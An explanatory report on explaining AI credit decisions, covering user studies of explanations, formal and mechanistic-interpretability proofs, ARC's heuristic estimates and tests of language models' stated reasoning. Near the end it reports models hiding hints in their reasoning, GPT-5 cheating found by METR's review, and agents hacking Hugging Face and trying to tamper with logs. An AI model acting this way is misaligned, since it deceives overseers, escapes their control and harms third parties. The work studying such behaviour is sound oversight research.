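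Results from medicine look better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. In one study, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, neurosurgical diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the doctors had the AI's assistance as well as its explanations, so most of the gain may have come from the AI's diagnoses. In a third, emergency physicians didn't change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions.

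Explanations from language models are newer and easier to read. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice on every car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also got a written explanation, and some saw two further verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details.

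| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 67% |

This matches explanation A in the loan example. Explanations significantly improved accuracy, by about three percentage points, because people followed more of the right advice. They didn't help people catch wrong advice, but each participant saw only four cars on which the model was wrong, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction. Every group would have been more accurate if it had always agreed with the model.

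The separate verdicts reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 42% to 36% on average. People took matching verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, people's decisions didn't change. Agreement may well be informative outside the laboratory, so it wasn't unreasonable for participants to rely on it. But a lender could create the same unjustified confidence by showing its staff SHAP and LIME charts that agree.

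Mishra and colleagues also cite two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The other found that AI advice improved people's performance, but explanations did not improve it further.

### Tests of the mathematical methods

Shapley values have had the most thorough test. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. These analysts are probably the closest to loan officers in any recent experiment. The cases came from real financial transactions and four other datasets, two of them about credit. Reviewers saw the model's score either alone or with a Shapley chart, and the charts used eight ways of filling in absent features.

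None of the eight explanation variants reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times as high. These estimates are very uncertain. For the best variant, the odds could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth lower to almost three quarters higher. The effect on confidence was clearer. Three variants raised the odds of a more confident answer by about 50% or more, though another hardly changed them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias. This is plausible, but they measured overall accuracy and didn't separately report how often analysts accepted wrong scores.

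They also checked whether standard computed measures of explanation quality, including one for faithfulness, predicted which charts people would find clear or use to make confident decisions. None was positively associated with perceived clarity or confidence, so a lender can't infer from a good faithfulness score that its staff will find an explanation clear.

Many other studies of Shapley charts mainly collect opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust, but they only rated example reports and didn't have to catch any errors. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* followed a system in real use and found that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at its SHAP explanations, but didn't test whether they understood them. A clinician interviewed for *Prescribing a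 dose of transparency* said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is," but most participants found the charts intuitive after a short introduction.

Results are less favorable in studies that do set tasks. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 36 of 46 people who had used LIME or SHAP said the explanation didn't give them enough information to judge a new case. In a task with German credit data in *OpenHEXAI* (2024), participants generally trusted LIME's explanations most, and their survey answers didn't reflect that LIME had made their decisions less fair by objective measures.

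*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactual explanations, which give a single new value, with interval ones, which give a range. Only the interval version significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. This is mildly encouraging for proposals to tell applicants the range over which advice holds, although greater reliance can include more reliance on wrong outputs.

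Abductive explanations have the strongest guarantees but the least evidence that they help people trust the right outputs. No published experiment appears to have given people formally computed abductive explanations and measured whether they rejected more wrong outputs. The nearest work concerns other explanations based on logic. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), people classified examples with the help of explanations from a logic program. Grouping details together improved understanding, and removing irrelevant ones reduced mental effort. These results give some support to the demand for explanations without unnecessary parts, but the experiment didn't involve catching a model's mistakes.

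*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* tested "abductive" explanations for stock trading and found that they led to better decisions than inductive ones when the AI was confident. However, the paper uses "abductive" to mean a style of reasoning, not a proved guarantee.

### Why don't explanations expose more errors?

This is partly because a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong output, as in the credit bureau example. The loan officer can catch such a mistake only if she has or can get information that the model doesn't have. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did.

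This suggests that some mathematical methods might be more useful than others. An abductive explanation lists facts that the officer can look up, while a Shapley value of −7/24 gives her only the feature's name to look up. This remains a conjecture until someone runs the experiment.

Checking an AI's advice also takes effort. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing that effort against the value of a correct answer. People are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet. A loan officer with two hundred refusals to review in a morning has good reason to skim, particularly if the lender measures her speed.

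Explanations can also overload people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible formula had distracted participants from the strange combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. In their fourth experiment, they told half of the 800 participants when an apartment was unusual. Among those who weren't told, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who didn't see it. The warning essentially eliminated this difference.

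Many people may not evaluate the content of an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants treated the mere presence of explanations as a sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The paper also reports a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 encouraged people to defer to wrong recommendations. If explanations affect trust mainly in this way, a certificate of mathematical correctness could increase misplaced trust, because an officer might think "proved" refers to the decision.

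### Which remedies work?

A lender could easily adapt the outlier warning by flagging applicants who are unlike those in the training data. Another simple remedy is to ask people for their own judgement first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, with 1,000 people, and those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model. The procedure also differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, so the order of the questions may not fully explain the improvement.

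Cognitive forcing makes it harder for people to accept an output without thinking. A system can ask them to commit to an answer before they see the advice, or require them to answer "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, while explanations based on features or examples had no effect. Its drawback is the extra work, which a busy lender may not want to take on.

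Raees and Papangelis also count second opinions as helpful, but Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a conflicting second opinion made people rely less on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation according to the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, it explained only its own answer, and when it was unsure, it also gave reasons for the alternative. People agreed with it less often in the unsure cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. They may have needed help finding the right answer as well as a reason to doubt the AI's.

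Nearly all this evidence comes from people with no professional stake in the task. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers. A lender could test its own loan officers by mixing applications with known errors, such as a default that belongs to someone else, into their ordinary cases. It could then count how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones the officers overturned, with and without explanations.

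## Do these methods reach large language models and agents?

Nobody appears to have published a proved explanation of a decision by a large language model, a network that writes text one token, or small piece, at a time. Lenders might use these models to read applicants' letters about disputed defaults. They might also use them as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, such as fetching a credit file, checking it and drafting a decision.

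### From three features to a whole letter

The loan model has eight possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible letters of 500 tokens. No position in a letter has a fixed meaning either, since the 212th token might be "not" in one letter and "Tuesday" in another.

An abductive explanation of a refusal would have to list tokens that guarantee the refusal whatever the other tokens are. But the other tokens could include a statement that the credit bureau has corrected its mistake, or an instruction to approve every application, so the explanation would probably need nearly the whole letter. Allowing only small changes, as with pixels, doesn't work for words, since deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning. Shapley values depend on the model's output when some words are absent, and it isn't clear what the letter should contain then.

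A developer could define larger features, such as "the letter disputes the default". A person or another model would then have to judge whether each letter has that feature, and a proof about the features wouldn't cover that judgement.

Language models also usually pick each token at random, using probabilities the network computes. If a model refuses an application 70% of the time, a lender who adds a guarantor and runs it once more would get an approval 30% of the time even if the guarantor made no difference. The lender needs roughly 90 runs of each version to tell a refusal rate of 70% from one of 50%. The lender could make the model always pick the most likely token, but the decision might then depend on trivial differences in wording.

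A correct explanation of an agent's last step can be useless if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose an agent copies somebody else's default into its notes at the third of 20 steps, then refuses a request at the last step because of that default. The explanation "refused because the notes record a default" is correct for the last step, but it leaves out the copying mistake. Errors in the explanations also accumulate. If a method explains each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it explains all 20 steps correctly only 82% of the time.

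### How big is the gap?

De Palma and colleagues computed verified explanations for networks as large as an image classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. PANDA's proofs that small changes can't alter a decision cover networks with up to 2.9 million parameters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites tests on a language model with 685 billion parameters, over 200,000 times as many as PANDA's network. Cryptographic proofs have covered GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, but they show only that the model produced a certain output.

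The worst-case work of exact verification grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units, so faster computers alone won't close this gap. Researchers are trying to shorten the proofs, prove properties of parts of a network, or do without proof.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

A standard verifier starts from a network's weights, without any information about what the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by reverse-engineering the network into steps that people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to shorten proofs about a network's accuracy.

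They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had about 8,300 weights. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each item in the input influences the output. These transformers learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, and to copy the number that got the most attention.

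Each proof consists of a program C, which calculates a figure from the weights, and a general argument that for any weights whatsoever

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy

The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gets the exact accuracy. Shorter programs exploit the structure of the network. For instance, Gross and colleagues prove that a model is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, with at most three distinct values. The program then needs to check only the simpler ones. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

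| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding two varying quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate more of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only how much the proof can establish changes. The proofs get weaker because the interpretation doesn't explain some small parts of the network. A proof has to allow for these parts combining in the worst possible way. In one case this made the bound on their combined effect orders of magnitude larger than the actual effect, and the proof established nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors from such parts don't build up. If they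 are right, proofs about networks with many layers will be much harder.

Even so, compact proofs offer a numerical measure of how good an explanation is, which bank supervisors say they lack. A more faithful interpretation generally gives a tighter bound on the model's accuracy for a proof of the same length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) also requires that the program computing the bound never overstate the accuracy, even when given a false interpretation. A lender therefore couldn't raise the bound above its model's true accuracy by inventing a flattering interpretation.

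Researchers used this kind of proof to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had published different explanations of networks that predict the result of performing one rearrangement of several objects after another. Neither explanation alone led to a useful bound on the networks' accuracy. A new explanation that drew on both led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, and the proof ran three times faster than trying every input. For the other networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too weak.

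The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied lacked the layers of nonlinear units that ordinary language models have. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed one such layer in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, using one rectangle per unit. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They counted any bound that put the error below 100% as meaningful, which shows how early this work is.

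An accuracy proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for predicting whether an applicant would have repaid a loan. A lender could instead try to prove that its network follows a written policy, such as the three-feature rule, for at least 95% of possible applicants. Such a proof would help an auditor more than the refused applicant, who might be among the other 5%.

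### Circuits that provably match the network

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out a particular task. To look for one, researchers switch off a component, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average, and check whether the network still behaves the same. They normally check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a proof. For a network f, a circuit C and a permitted error δ, they require

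|C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within distance ε of the chosen examples

A verifier bounds the difference between the outputs of the circuit and the full network, which are placed side by side and given the same input. A second guarantee covers cases where the switched-off components output any values they could have produced for inputs in a given region. A third guarantee is that the circuit is minimal, because a circuit that includes nearly all of the network explains little about it.

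Removing components one at a time doesn't always produce a minimal circuit. Suppose one unit in a lender's network adds three points for a certain postcode and another takes three points off. Removing either one changes the score, so the search keeps both, even though removing both would leave the score unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions that guarantee this property.

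The table compares the two approaches on four image networks, with each circuit covering small changes to three test images.

| Network | Components in total | Circuit found by sampling | Share of these that held across the region | Proved circuit | Time to find the proved circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16 | 46.5% | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | 27.6% | 30 | 17 minutes |
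| Handwritten digits | 31 | 13 | 19.2% | 16 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 6 | 9.5% | 7 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits necessarily held, because the search removes a component only when the verifier confirms that it can go. The more important finding is that more than half of the circuits found by sampling, the usual method, stopped matching the network somewhere close to the images used to find them. Most published circuits in language models also rest on samples, so similar failures are likely there.

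The traffic-sign network has about 273,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. A circuit also consists of parts of a network rather than facts about an applicant, so someone would still have to work out what those parts respond to before using the circuit to explain a refusal.

### Estimates in place of proofs

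Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid the build-up of errors is to stop assuming the worst case. This is the idea behind heuristic arguments, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has studied since 2022. A heuristic argument assumes that quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

Suppose the lender wants to know what share of applicants its model approves, and each feature is "yes" for half of the applicants. Treating the features as independent gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, without running the model on anybody. If the applicants with a clean record are exactly those with a guarantor, the answer falls to 1/4. The first argument was reasonable but wrong, and the new fact corrects it, whereas a valid proof can't fail in this way.

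The method is most attractive for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe, whereas random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case.

ARC's central conjecture sets a standard for such estimates. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of

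variance of the output / N

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time. The algorithm must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. ARC calls such an algorithm "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, acknowledges that the word has no clear definition.

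The latest results come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Its method tracks the average, spread and correlations of a network's internal values from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, about 330,000 weights, the method's squared error was around 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With two hidden layers the error was around 1,000 times smaller, but with eight the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method could also estimate probabilities about 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error under 30%.

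All these networks were untrained, with random weights. Trained networks are an open problem. ARC's earlier tests on language models with one to four layers were less encouraging. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, methods that used the model's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than the best methods that only ran the model.

For accountability, the bigger difficulty is that people may not be able to use these explanations. ARC expects that they may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm would process them. ARC doesn't require that algorithm to be able to verify them either. Verification would multiply the running time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. An auditor could check the estimates against test results for common events, but for rare events she would have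 to trust whoever produced the explanation.

Another of ARC's ideas, mechanistic anomaly detection, would suit a lender better. It would flag an output that looks normal but arises for an unusual reason, such as a loan refusal that depends on the postcode when refusals normally depend on the credit record. However, nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

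### The model's own account

People who want to know why a language model did something usually read what it wrote. Many models produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. It is easy to read and takes little extra computation, but the same network generates it, and it may not match the computation behind the answer.

The most common test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful uses hints. Researchers add a clue to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the clue. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites two studies with very different results. In a 2025 study, reasoning models disclosed the hints they had used in only 1 to 20% of cases. A 2026 study of 12 models with published weights found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, and training method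 predicted it better than model size did.

Part of the spread may come from the tests themselves. Scores change with the classifier that judges whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one kind of hint on one set of questions. Other tests cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes to see whether the answer changes. In one such experiment, cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, steps after the first 70 to 85% of the reasoning had no influence on the answer.

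Laboratories also study the internal computations of their models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Yip and colleagues also point to evidence that the features researchers extract from the largest models don't capture all of those models' structure. These studies can show that a stated reason is false, but they take too much expert work to repeat for every loan refusal.

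Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

Accountability for agents has so far depended on records like these. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what about 1,200 agents had done and why. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to commit to each log entry as it is made.

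### Explaining a refusal by a language model

The US guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI, but under both the GDPR and American credit law, a deployer can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision.

The safest approach is Leonelli's, in which the language model only extracts facts and a readable rule makes the decision. It is safest because every method that works on the loan model then works on the decision too.

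If the language model does make the decision, the lender should treat its reasoning as a hypothesis to test rather than simply forward it to the applicant. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes such a test, which changes the factors cited as decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implies. Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing our applicant was that she had no guarantor. The lender adds a guarantor to her file and runs the model 50 times. If it approves her every time, the lender can be 95% confident that the model approves this altered application in at least 94% of runs.

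This guarantee is modest, but it does bound the error, requires no access to the weights, and works for a model of any size. It also supports the sort of counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested. However, it covers only one altered application and one version of the model, so it doesn't show that lacking a guarantor would be enough for the model to refuse any other applicant.

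The lender should also change facts that the reasoning didn't mention. If changing the postcode cuts the refusal rate from 70% to 40%, the stated reasons were incomplete. If the system is an agent, the lender should rerun every step from the altered fact onwards, because testing only the last step would miss a false loan default copied into the agent's notes at the third step.

The lender can run these tests only if it has kept the full input, the instructions, the model version, the sampling settings and the agent's search results, and if the model is still available. Vendors withdraw old versions, and an applicant may complain two years after her refusal, so the lender should run the tests before it sends the letter.
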